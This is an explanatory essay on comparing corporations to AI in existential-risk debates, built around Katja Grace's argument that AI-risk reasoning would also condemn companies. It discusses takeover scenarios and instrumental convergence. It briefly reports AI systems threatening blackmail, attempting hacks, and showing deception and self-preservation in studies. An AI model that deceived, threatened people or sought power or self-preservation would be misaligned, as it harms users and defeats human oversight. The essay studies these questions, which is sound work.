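# Corporations as a comparison for AI in debates about AI risk

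## The comparison and the conclusions drawn from it

People who debate the dangers of artificial intelligence often compare AI systems to corporations. A large company can do things that no single person could, such as designing a rocket. It pursues goals, usually profit or a higher share price, that overlap a good deal with humanity's but are not the same. Many researchers worry that advanced AI will combine these traits in a more extreme form. In this comparison, called the *corporation-as-AI analogy*, companies are a precedent for AI because they are powerful artificial agents that people have lived with for centuries. People have drawn sharply different conclusions from it. Some are reassured because humanity has survived corporations so far. Others point to the damage companies have done and ask why anyone would build something more powerful. Still others think that fears about AI are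 really fears about corporations.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) that corporations meet the standard textbook definition of an agent, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. They own property, sign contracts, make plans and spend resources to carry them out. Their memory is stored in databases, memos and the heads of their staff. A big company is also a separate agent from its boss. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and that the artificial agents that deserved attention were corporations, which already controlled a large part of the world's wealth.

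### Basic terms

An *optimizer* is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal, whether or not it has a mind. A thermostat is a very simple example. Kuipers calls corporations intelligent but doubts that they are conscious, and the analogy doesn't require them to be. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on the goals of AI systems, similarly uses "agent" for anything whose behaviour we can usefully describe as the pursuit of goals.

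Optimizers differ in how far they will go to reach a goal. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, imagines a range of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also opens and closes the windows. The one at the far end upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. This last one is close to what theorists call a utility maximizer, which always takes the action that scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes. Most things that pursue goals, including people, fall short of this. They work toward something in familiar circumstances and pass up many opportunities. The analogy depends heavily on where corporations fall in this range, because the most frightening arguments about AI concern systems at the far end.

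A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that differ from what the people affected, or its makers, want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, which nobody had intended. This definition can cause confusion because it doesn't specify whose wishes count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a particular party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A cigarette company can serve its shareholders faithfully and still be badly misaligned with smokers. The classic worry about AI is worse, because the system fails to serve even the people who built it. So an example of one kind of misalignment is not automatically evidence about the other.

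A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for what people value. Profit is one example. A bakery makes money mostly by baking bread that people want, so its profit tracks something worthwhile. It could also make money by adding a cheap filler that customers can't taste, and then its profit would no longer track what they value. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita's comparison of AI with company management, in which investors can write some rules for managers, as programmers can for AI, but neither can write a rule for every situation. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable AI agents often exploit flaws in a badly specified reward, and so score higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective than weaker agents do. If that pattern holds widely, we can infer little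 about a much more capable optimizer from the good behaviour of a moderately capable one.

Profit is only roughly a company's goal. People who think the law requires companies to pursue profit often quote *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan decision according to which a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Kuipers, drawing on later legal scholarship, concluded that directors may also weigh the interests of employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this as serving the shareholders' long-term interest.

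In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A chess computer does not qualify, because it only plays chess. Bostrom said that companies do not qualify either. They can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one person. His example was that you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So anyone who calls corporations superintelligent is using the word more loosely than the risk literature does.

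The *paperclip maximizer* comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, so it converts first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no malice but treats them as raw material or obstacles. Bostrom used the example to illustrate that great intelligence need not come with humanlike motives.

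### The case for existential risk in three premises

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of permanent ruin to humanity's future. Grace set out the usual argument that AI poses one, in order to look for holes in it. Shortened, it runs:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be very bad by human standards.
3. Systems with such goals will be able to prevail over people.

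Grace's reasons for the first premise are partly economic, since customers will pay for a system that achieves a given objective without a person planning the steps. Training may also produce goal-seeking systems that nobody set out to build. Finally, a system with inconsistent goals may have some reason to make them consistent, because acting on one can undermine another.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. A system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to acquire resources, protect itself and resist interference, because these help with nearly everything. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, explains how even a goal as dull as making paperclips could become lethal. Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, and some writers think that leaving out even one would spoil the result. Goals that are useful for a while and then disastrous look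 easier to find. Grace gives the example of an AI system told only to maximize a company's revenue, which might enrich the firm for years before it had the means to pursue revenue in openly destructive ways. Finally, even developers who had found a good goal would lack a reliable way to make an AI system adopt it.

Two scenarios support the third premise, one fast and one slow. In the fast one, AI improves itself or invents decisive technology, and humanity loses quickly. In the slow one, AI systems gather money and influence, as the more intelligent party tends to, until people no longer decide much. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in defining the result as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible.

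Grace thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely. The evidence has grown unevenly since 2022. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies of properties that would help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". In their scheme, that phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the properties showed up in some form, but often in artificial tests, and no study did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Their evidence also covers systems only up to mid-2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that misaligned AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These attempts make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI agents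 will act against people's wishes. They give much less support to the third premise, because attempting a break-in takes far less than prevailing over organised human opposition.

### What people conclude

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, observed in 2018 that people who accept the analogy draw different conclusions from it, mostly along political lines. Some decide that corporations clearly threaten human values and should be controlled much more tightly or abolished. Others are not worried about AI. They reason that companies have helped make people enormously richer over the past couple of centuries, with only minor side effects, and that there seems little to fear if a misaligned superintelligence does the same. A third group notes that society keeps companies useful without humans dying out, and hopes to learn from how it does so. Miles set aside the dispute between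 the first two groups and addressed the third, partly with a toy model of how well teams perform.

The argument from prosperity is a *deflationary use* of the analogy, meaning one that makes misaligned AI look manageable, familiar or not especially dangerous. The search for lessons can also be deflationary, but someone can study company law for ideas and still think that controlling AI will be extremely hard. The *alarming use* is to cite corporate harms as evidence of what misaligned optimizers do and conclude that misaligned AI would be dangerous. Wanting corporations restrained is a separate view, which someone can hold without having any opinion about AI.

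Miles's division leaves out two claims that are very common in the same debates. According to the *displacement claim*, whose best-known advocate is the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, fear of AI is really a misdirected fear of capitalism. According to the *corporate-power claim*, the danger lies in the power that AI gives to companies, rather than in machines acting on their own. This second claim barely needs the analogy, because companies could become too powerful by owning AI systems even if they were nothing like them.

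### How to test an argument from analogy

In an argument from analogy, two things resemble each other in certain known ways, one of them has some further feature, and the conclusion is that the other probably has it too. Counting the resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument, because a resemblance can weaken the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. By a count of resemblances, the argument would be stronger for Mars today, but it is weaker because cold works against life.

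The argument depends on the link between the shared feature and the outcome. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse required this link to be causal, and ruled out analogies in which an essential part of it fails in the new case. Paul Bartha later required a clear connection in the familiar case and no critical difference that would break it in the unfamiliar one. By these standards, the feature that companies share with AI must cause the outcome in companies, and no difference between the two may stop it from causing the same outcome in AI.

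The test can be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. But he also called for an experiment to check his guess, and a comparable experiment would be harder to arrange with a superintelligence. An analogy may also be too weak to show that AI is probably dangerous but strong enough to show that the possibility deserves investigation.

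Suppose a dye factory dumps its waste into a river because that is the cheapest way to get rid of it. After some years, the town council downstream imposes a fine large enough to stop the dumping. Two people who agree on these facts can still draw different conclusions about misaligned AI. One who focuses on the dumping will conclude that such AI would do harm, while one who focuses on the fine will conclude that people can control it.

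The company dumped its waste because it pursued profit and its accounts left out the harm to fish. An AI system with an equally narrow target would have the same reason to do damage, so this half of the comparison transfers fairly well. Grace cautions, however, that developers train AI on very large numbers of human examples, and a system might learn human values about as accurately as image generators have learned human faces. The gap between the system's values and human values would then be much smaller than the one between profit and a clean river. Even if the gap is wide, a polluted river is evidence of harm, but concluding that AI would cause extinction takes further premises about power.

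The dumping stopped for other reasons. People could see that the water had changed colour. The company needed customers and a licence, it could not act faster than the council could meet, and its managers did not want to end up in court. A superintelligent machine might share none of these weaknesses. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personhood for AI, stresses a related difference, which is that corporations consist of people and their decisions can be traced back to human agents and shareholders. This difference may defeat the reassuring argument, but it hardly matters to the argument about narrow targets, because the dye works polluted the river even though its managers were human.

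People have drawn different conclusions from the comparison. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the three premises and counted the result against the risk argument, because few people regard companies as an extinction threat. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted her description of corporations as powerful, power-seeking systems that people more or less keep under control, and suggested that those who are especially afraid of AI might answer that corporations scare them almost as much. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the same forum, disputes her choice of comparison. It argues that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and that if the largest risks will come from the most powerful AI systems, those systems should be compared with the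 most powerful human organisations. Several of those organisations have nuclear arsenals, and their record is much less reassuring than that of companies.

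## Earlier critics who described society as a machine

People worried about losing control of their creations, including the organizations they belonged to, long before anyone debated AI risk. Between 1863 and 1977, five writers tried to explain how this could happen. Some thought machinery was escaping human control, while others thought it was large organizations or the habit of preferring whatever works best. People who compare corporations to AI use parts of these arguments, often without the reasoning behind them.

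### Machines that evolve through human service

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He signed it "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People copy and improve the designs that serve them and stop making the others. The watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thought it might one day drive clocks to extinction. He compared the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table.

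People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, so this process doesn't depend on machines wanting anything. Butler expected self-regulation to become for machines what intellect had been for humans, leaving people as the inferior race. He thought the machines would treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to build and repair them. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if his readers thought this was impossible, their servitude had already begun.

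Butler developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. The scholar who persuaded the country to do this adds competition to the argument. He says that people prosper by building better machines and suffer for using worse ones, so anyone who stops improving their machines loses out.

The obvious objection to Butler's argument is that people choose which machines get made. Better watches may spread only because people like them. Butler saw this, and had a second Erewhonian scholar argue that machines are extra limbs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later called Butler's remarks figures of speech rather than science. That seems a fair description of Butler's talk of a master race, but part of his argument still holds. Many sensible choices can add up to a dependence on machines that nobody chose, and that dependence can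 be hard to reverse even if the machines have no minds.

### Organizations with people as their parts

In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford (1967) thought that the first great machine was made of people. He called it the *megamachine* and traced it to the kingdoms of ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia. He borrowed an engineer's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that performs work under human control, and the gangs that built the pyramids fitted this definition.

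In Mumford's account, a megamachine needs a way to make people obey and a way to send them orders. Kings got obedience by claiming divine authority. Mumford pointed to the Third Dynasty of Ur, a busy period of construction in which every king except the founder claimed to be a god. Scribes and overseers transmitted the orders, and the division of labour reduced each person's work to simple, repeatable tasks. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) listed timekeeping by the stars, written records and organized conquest among the innovations that accompanied the megamachine. He believed that modern states had rebuilt it with nuclear weapons and computers, and that people put up with it partly because it gave them a share of the goods.

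The pharaoh directed the pyramid builders, so Mumford's best example is about a few people controlling many others. That is closer to the corporate-power claim than to the fear of a system that nobody controls. His label also covers so much, from Egyptian work gangs to the Pentagon, that it is hard to say what would count against it. But it would be unfair to call him a fatalist. According to its jacket, his first volume shows that the errors of modern society are not inevitable and that people can overcome them.

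Wiener came much closer to the modern comparison. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and wrote about its social consequences for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He warned there that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally. His example was W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory.

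Another problem is that a machine that learns need not make the decisions people would have made. In Wiener's chess example, a learning machine may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely if its designers don't build in the rules as fixed constraints.

He then extended the warning to organizations, including government bureaus, big laboratories, armies and corporations. When an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it hardly matters that the raw material is flesh and blood. If we ask it the wrong question, we will get the wrong answer, just as we would from a metal machine. A company told to raise its sales, for example, may do so in ways that the people who gave the order would have hated had they foreseen them, which is recognizably the problem of the proxy objective.

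In 1948, a Dominican friar named Dubarle reviewed one of Wiener's earlier books in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine for governing. It would collect data on markets and public opinion, and make the state the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He was more afraid that some people would use it to control the rest, or that political leaders would adopt equally mechanical methods without the machine. He believed both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this with game theory, the mathematics of strategy.

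If the fault lies with the people who give the orders, it is not clear what we learn by calling the organization a machine, even one of flesh and blood, as Wiener did. The people in it can also understand an order and refuse it, which a monkey's paw can't do. Wiener himself had refused when a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947. But he admitted in the letter that the researcher could get the paper anyway with enough effort. One person's refusal achieves little if the organization can get what it wants without them, so it takes many people refusing, or a few who are very hard to replace.

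In a later article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener added that people may be able to criticize a machine in theory but still be too late in practice, because the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. This argument relies on speed, which is one of the clearest differences between a computer and a committee.

### Methods that crowd out purposes

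In *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that *technique* had developed a momentum of its own. He used the term for any standardized method for getting a result, whether in engineering, administration, law or propaganda, and he blamed technique rather than machines or organizations.

Ellul argued that once people can measure how well two methods work, the better one wins automatically. There is no personal choice between 3 and 4, he said, because 4 is larger, and the same is true of two methods when one is plainly more efficient. In his view, someone who seems to be choosing is only recording the result. For example, he thought that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, whether to have it is no longer a real question. He contrasted this with the sixteenth century, when the great sword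 of the Swiss soldiers came in at least nine forms because smiths cared about its beauty as well as how well it killed.

Ellul thought that people lose sight of their purposes as their methods multiply. He argued that people once wanted technology for comfort and a longer life, but now give up comfort to develop more technology. He gave the example of the scientists who lived in isolation in the desert at Los Alamos because their experiments were so dangerous.

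A method can only be efficient at producing a particular result. One operation may save more lives while another leaves patients in less pain, and measurement can't settle which of these a patient should care about. Ellul's own examples include industrialists who had concentrated their factories as far as possible and then started to break them up again, and others who accepted lower output per head in return for steadier production. In each case somebody had to decide which result mattered more, though Ellul insisted that these were only improvements in method.

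A reasonable defence of Ellul is that competition may decide which result counts. If customers buy the cheapest sword, a smith who spends a week on the hilt will go out of business, whatever he thinks of beauty. But then the pressure comes from competition, and a law or a guild can sometimes change what people compete on, so technique would be much less independent than Ellul said.

Critics often accuse writers like Ellul of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along its own path and society follows. Much of what he wrote supports the charge, including his statement that it was "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". In his foreword to the American edition, he was milder and allowed that things might change if enough people became aware of the danger. The two passages are hard to reconcile. If awareness could help, his claim that technique selects its own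 next step can hold only when nobody resists.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to keep what was right in this tradition. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he separated two ideas that people tend to conflate as determinism. The first is that a society's technology affects everything else in it. The second is that technological change is the most important cause of social change. People can lose control of a technology even if the second idea is false.

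Winner argued for a weaker kind of necessity. People freely choose to have cars, but they then need roads, fuel, repair shops and traffic laws, each of which has requirements of its own. The first choice commits them to a long series of others that they mostly didn't consider. Winner called a related process *reverse adaptation*, which Mars Hill Audio, in its introduction to an excerpt from the book, describes as adjusting human ends to match the available means. For example, a school that buys a machine to mark multiple-choice tests may start to teach whatever those tests can measure. He thought that large technical organizations did this on a grand scale by influencing the agencies that were supposed to regulate them, encouraging demand for their products, and looking for a new mission when the old one ran out.

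One of Winner's main examples was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. As he read it, Victor Frankenstein's great mistake was to make the creature and then run away, without considering how it would live among people. Winner answered the charge of determinism in the same way, arguing that people lose control of what they have made largely because they don't attend to it, so they could in principle regain control. He suggested disconnecting or dismantling some technical systems for a while to find out how much people had come to depend on them.

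Someone could object that "autonomous" is the wrong word. If the school changes its lessons to suit the machine, it is teachers and administrators who change them, perhaps to defend a budget. Talk of technology out of control can obscure their responsibility. Winner largely accepted this point in later work and presented his approach as a complement to explanations based on social forces. Reverse adaptation is a useful idea because we can look for cases of it. If an organization changed its stated purpose to fit an expensive capability it had already acquired, Winner's account has some support.

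### What reached the modern analogy

The modern analogy took much from Wiener, especially the idea that an organization can behave like a machine even though its parts are people. The monkey's paw has become a standard illustration of a badly specified goal. The analogy also still uses Butler's idea of selection without intention, since companies that pursue profit tend to outlast those that don't, whatever their founders wanted.

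Ellul and Mumford blamed whole societies, whereas the corporation-as-AI analogy usually requires a single firm with a goal that we can compare with an AI system's. Ellul found technique in hospitals, armies and trade unions, and thought it made hardly any difference whether a society was communist. Mumford's megamachine was an entire social order. When the novelist Charles Stross called companies "slow AI", he meant individual firms, though writers who describe markets as information processors have kept the older interest in whole systems. If Ellul was right, abolishing corporations would solve very little, because whatever replaced them would adopt the same methods.

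Ellul and Winner described organizations that lose their original goals. Such an organization keeps its equipment and staff busy, and revises its purpose to suit them. Giving it a better goal may not help much, since it could drift away from that one too. The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, pursues one fixed goal regardless of the harm. These books are therefore weak support for the fear of an optimizer with a fixed and terrible goal. They better support the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any sudden takeover.

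Most of these critics did not predict a separate machine mind, so it would be a mistake to cite them as early forecasters of an AI takeover. Butler did predict one, though mockingly. Wiener took the possibility seriously in principle but saw no sign of it in the machines of the 1950s. Ellul treated "thinking machines" as one more technique, which people had introduced to cope with the others.

### Corporations and states as the first artificial agents

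The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis made the link to AI explicit in *The First Machine Intelligences*, his essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He credited Wiener with seeing that the first artificial intelligences already existed as corporations and government bureaus. Hillis called these organizations hybrid superintelligences because they combine people with the information technology that lets them coordinate. A modern airline, for example, could not operate without its computers.

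Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, described governments and corporations as "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" designed to serve people. In a talk published by Edge, he said that such intelligences were far more powerful than people in some respects, much weaker in others, and probably not conscious. He added that they had developed goals that did not necessarily match those of their creators, owners or the people who kept them running.

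That last claim is the important one, and it is hard to test. Suppose an oil company lobbies against a carbon tax. The company might be pursuing a goal that no one in it personally holds, or its executives might simply want their bonuses. Hillis's description fits the first case much better. A goal that persisted after the staff, managers and owners had all changed would support his description, but a skeptic could still say that each new group had the same incentives as the last. Hillis also uses "superintelligence" more loosely than Bostrom does.

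The precedent did not reassure Hillis. He thought that new machine intelligences might act in the interests of states, corporations or themselves, though he also imagined a future in which they served all of humanity and helped individuals hold their own against big organizations. Unlike Wiener in 1954, he was writing about machines that might have aims of their own, and about existing organizations that would compete to shape them.

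The political scientist David Runciman made the fullest historical case in *The Handover* (2023), arguing that people began building artificial agents several centuries ago, when they created the modern state and the corporation. A state can borrow money that its citizens' grandchildren will repay, because it outlives its rulers. According to *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a review posted on Slashdot, Runciman compares the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI with limited autonomy. This puts the corporation below the state, which granted it that autonomy.

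Runciman's use of the analogy is neither wholly deflationary nor wholly alarming. According to the publisher's description of his book *The Handover*, states and corporations have made people richer, safer and healthier, but may yet destroy us. He also thinks the comparison has limits, and the Kirkus review quotes him as calling them "both like and unlike AIs". He expects the future to depend less on how individuals get along with AI than on what states and corporations do with it. If he is right, these institutions are more than a precedent for AI, because they will own it, regulate it and fight over it.

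## The argument that AI risk reasoning would also condemn corporations

If states and corporations are artificial agents with their own goals, people have lived with such agents for centuries, and humanity has survived. In August 2022, Grace used this observation to object to the case for existential risk from AI. The objection came last in her essay, after many narrower ones, and addressed the argument as a whole. She argued that if the reasoning about AI were sound, it would also show that corporations are an existential threat. In philosophers' terms, her objection is that the case for AI risk "proves too much". This is a deflationary use of the analogy, though a more careful one than most.

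### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI"

Grace kept the three premises of the risk argument, along with most of the reasons for them, and changed what they were about.

The first premise becomes the claim that any given corporation will probably pursue goals. This is easy to accept, because goal-directed behaviour is as valuable in a company as in a machine. Grace struck out one of the original reasons, that machine-learning training might produce goal-seeking systems by accident, and didn't think the argument needed it.

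Applied to corporations, the second premise is that their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and the reasons for it are nearly the same as for AI. Nobody knows how to write human values into a company's charter, and a company with almost any goal has a reason to seek resources and influence. Founders also have no reliable way to give a company one specific goal, and a mission statement is not enough.

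The third premise is that corporations with bad goals could take control of the future, quickly or slowly. If power tends to go to whoever is more intelligent, and a big company is far more intelligent than one person, then power should go to companies.

Applied to corporations, the argument for AI risk implies that they will probably ruin the future. Grace thought this pointed to real problems with companies, but not ones that people generally consider existential threats.

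Grace also anticipated the answers that companies are safe because the people in them can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. She replied that anyone who relies on such a difference must add it to the original argument, so that the argument applies to AI but not to companies. For example, someone who says that companies aren't smart enough must say roughly how smart something has to be to be dangerous, and give reasons to expect AI to become that smart.

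Grace did not conclude from this that AI is safe, and she still called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

### A gap in the argument, or evidence about AI

Showing that a warning is incomplete is different from showing that the thing it warns about is safe. If someone warns you not to eat a mushroom because it is a fungus and some fungi are deadly, you could reply that this reasoning would also rule out the button mushrooms in the supermarket. You would be right that the warning leaves something out, but you would have learned nothing about whether the mushroom in your hand is safe. To find out, you would need to know whether it is closely related to a button mushroom.

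The comparison with corporations can show that the argument for AI risk has a gap without showing that AI is safe. The claim that there is a gap is hard to reject, and it doesn't require companies to be much like AI. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (August 2024) makes this modest claim, noting that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". The stronger claim, that the record of companies should make us less worried about AI, does depend on how alike the two are.

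Someone could also accept the conclusion about corporations and hold that companies, or the competition between them, will eventually ruin the future, but so slowly that AI will probably ruin it first. None of the premises would then need to be revised. Someone who takes this view has to explain why people have become so much richer as companies have grown. One possible explanation is that pursuing a proxy objective can be good for people up to a point and bad for them beyond it. For example, an advertisement that tells people about a better kettle helps them, but an advertisement that almost nobody can resist sells even more kettles without helping the people who buy them.

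### Whether a company can outgrow humanity

The most important change is to the third premise. Grace defined superhuman AI as AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A system like that has no obvious way to defeat eight billion people, so the premise looks doubtful for AI as well as for companies. But developers are unlikely to stop there, so a better premise would be that people will keep building more capable AI until some system, or group of systems, could overpower humanity. A similar premise about companies is hard to defend, because even the largest company employs a tiny fraction of the world's population, and the more people it hires, the more effort it must spend coordinating them.

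This repair assumes that people will keep wanting more capable systems. Some of their goals, such as ending all disease, are very hard to achieve. Others get harder as rivals improve. A political party that uses AI to place its advertisements gains an advantage until the other party does the same, and then both want a better system.

Grace gives a reason to doubt that this demand will produce dangerous agents. If systems that pursue goals relentlessly tend to go badly wrong, they should also go wrong in smaller ways, and customers will prefer tamer ones. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Her argument seems right when customers can see the damage and suffer it themselves. But Grace admits that some of the harm will fall on other people, so customers will probably choose more goal-directed systems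 than would be best for society. They would also get no warning from a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave.

How far AI exceeds human ability matters a great deal. Grace suggests that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. Companies may be a helpful precedent for systems near the bottom of this range, but they provide very little evidence about systems near the top.

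The amount of power needed to take over may also rise. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller force with modern weapons could probably have managed it. Yet no soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. Soldiers plotting a coup must also trust one another, which is difficult when they are all breaking an oath. By the time AI systems could have overpowered the world of 2022, people may have other AI systems to defend them, much as rivals and regulators limit what any one company can do. This defense would work less well if AI systems could conspire more easily than soldiers can, perhaps because many of them were copies of each other.

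The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a simple model of a world with many AI systems. Suppose, for example, that a superintelligence has a 30% chance of sharing human aims. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain instead of fighting, the 30% that share human aims will end up with roughly 30% of the world's resources, so humanity will survive. Most people would much rather have a guaranteed 30% of the resources than a 30% chance of getting all of them. But Cappelen and colleagues also describe how this could fail. The systems might fight, or the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily even if the others tried to stop them. The systems that share human aims might also be weaker bargainers, if making them safe makes them less capable.

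### The people inside the company

Another reply is that corporations consist of people, which bears on both the second and third premises. Managers and staff bring their own values to work, so a company's goals stay partly human whatever its charter says. They also quarrel over pay and promotion, refuse some orders and leak others to journalists, which makes it hard for a company to conspire against everyone else. Anyone who repairs the argument this way must add the premise that AI systems won't depend on people as companies do.

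Grace distinguishes values that are good enough in themselves from values that aren't, but whose holders can be kept in line by incentives. Most of the time, even very evil people do nothing too terrible, because it wouldn't be in their interest. Profit seems to be a goal of the second kind. A supermarket doesn't have to care about its customers to avoid poisoning them, because it would lose their business and end up in court if it did. Grace thinks incentives probably work on a narrower range of values when the agent is more capable. If so, the same goal could be safe in a company and dangerous in an AI system, and the second premise is partly about power as well as goals.

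Something similar is true of the incentive to take over. Grace points out that controlling the universe would help with almost any goal, including her own goal of finding some good romance, but it would be so difficult that she never considers it. She imagines AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share while staying roughly within the law. In her scenario, people buy huge amounts of stuff and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to sell more. Real companies seem to be in this position. Grace agrees that an AI system would probably find a takeover much easier, but she asks how much easier. We can't learn this from companies, because a takeover was out of reach for them.

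AI Impacts also suggests that people could handle AI the way they handle companies. A company is more competent than any one of its customers, but customers can find out whether it is trustworthy and make it compete for their business. Someone cheated by their bank can switch to another, provided they notice and an honest bank is available. Competition between AI systems would give people much less protection if all the leading systems had the same hidden fault.

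### Governments as the harder comparison

Grace's argument looks weaker if we replace "AI" with "government", since the strongest states are far more powerful than any company.

Governments fit both versions of the third premise well. They have built enough nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe very quickly, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results. But no government has ever ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever. New technology might remove either limit, though that is far from certain.

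This comparison challenges Grace's observation that powerful organizations have not turned out to be existentially dangerous, but it doesn't fix any of the premises. If some organizations are that dangerous, the risk argument is not absurd for implying that they are.

Companies behave well partly because governments are strong enough to restrain them. No government would let an oil company keep its own nuclear missiles, and powerful governments may well restrain any company that threatens to rival them. The good record of companies is therefore encouraging about AI systems that governments can restrain, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that they can't.

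Governments are supposed to protect their citizens and answer to them, whereas companies answer mainly to their owners. This difference hardly makes the record of governments more reassuring, because they still built nuclear weapons that could kill most of the people they were supposed to protect. A defender of Grace could fairly reply that these governments have also avoided nuclear war since 1945, which may show that they manage the danger well or that they have been lucky.

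Philosophers have recently had a similar argument about AI and nation-states. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputed the claim by Cappelen and colleagues that extremely powerful AI systems would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. He pointed out that states often have conflicting goals without inevitably destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic but argued that AI might be different. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, since each fears the damage others could do to it. Deterrence only works between parties of roughly comparable power, and people may have no way to threaten a superintelligence.

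Their other reason is that they were considering what might go wrong over thousands of years, and thought that states do run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe over such a period. An annual risk of 1 in 2,000 adds up to about 4% over an eighty-year life, but about 92% over 5,000 years. If we apply the same standard to companies, a few centuries without disaster is not very long.

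### What 424 years without an extinction can show

We can estimate how much reassurance the record of companies provides, though the calculations here are rough and the author's own. If we count from the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, no corporation has caused human extinction in 424 years.

Suppose corporations have the same chance *p* of causing extinction each year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without an extinction is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the *rule of three*. For *n* = 424, this is about 0.7% a year.

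An annual risk of 0.7% adds up to about 50% over a century: 1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁰⁰. So the record alone can't rule out a 50% chance that corporations will destroy humanity in the next hundred years.

This is an upper limit. For a best guess, we could use Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible value of *p* as equally likely before we look at the record. It gives a 100/525 chance of extinction over the next century, or about 19%. Hardly anyone thinks companies are that dangerous, so most people's confidence in them must come mostly from something other than the record, probably from what they know about how companies work. For example, they know that a company stops functioning if its staff don't come to work. Grace wanted people to include this kind of fact in the argument, and we can then ask whether it is true of AI.

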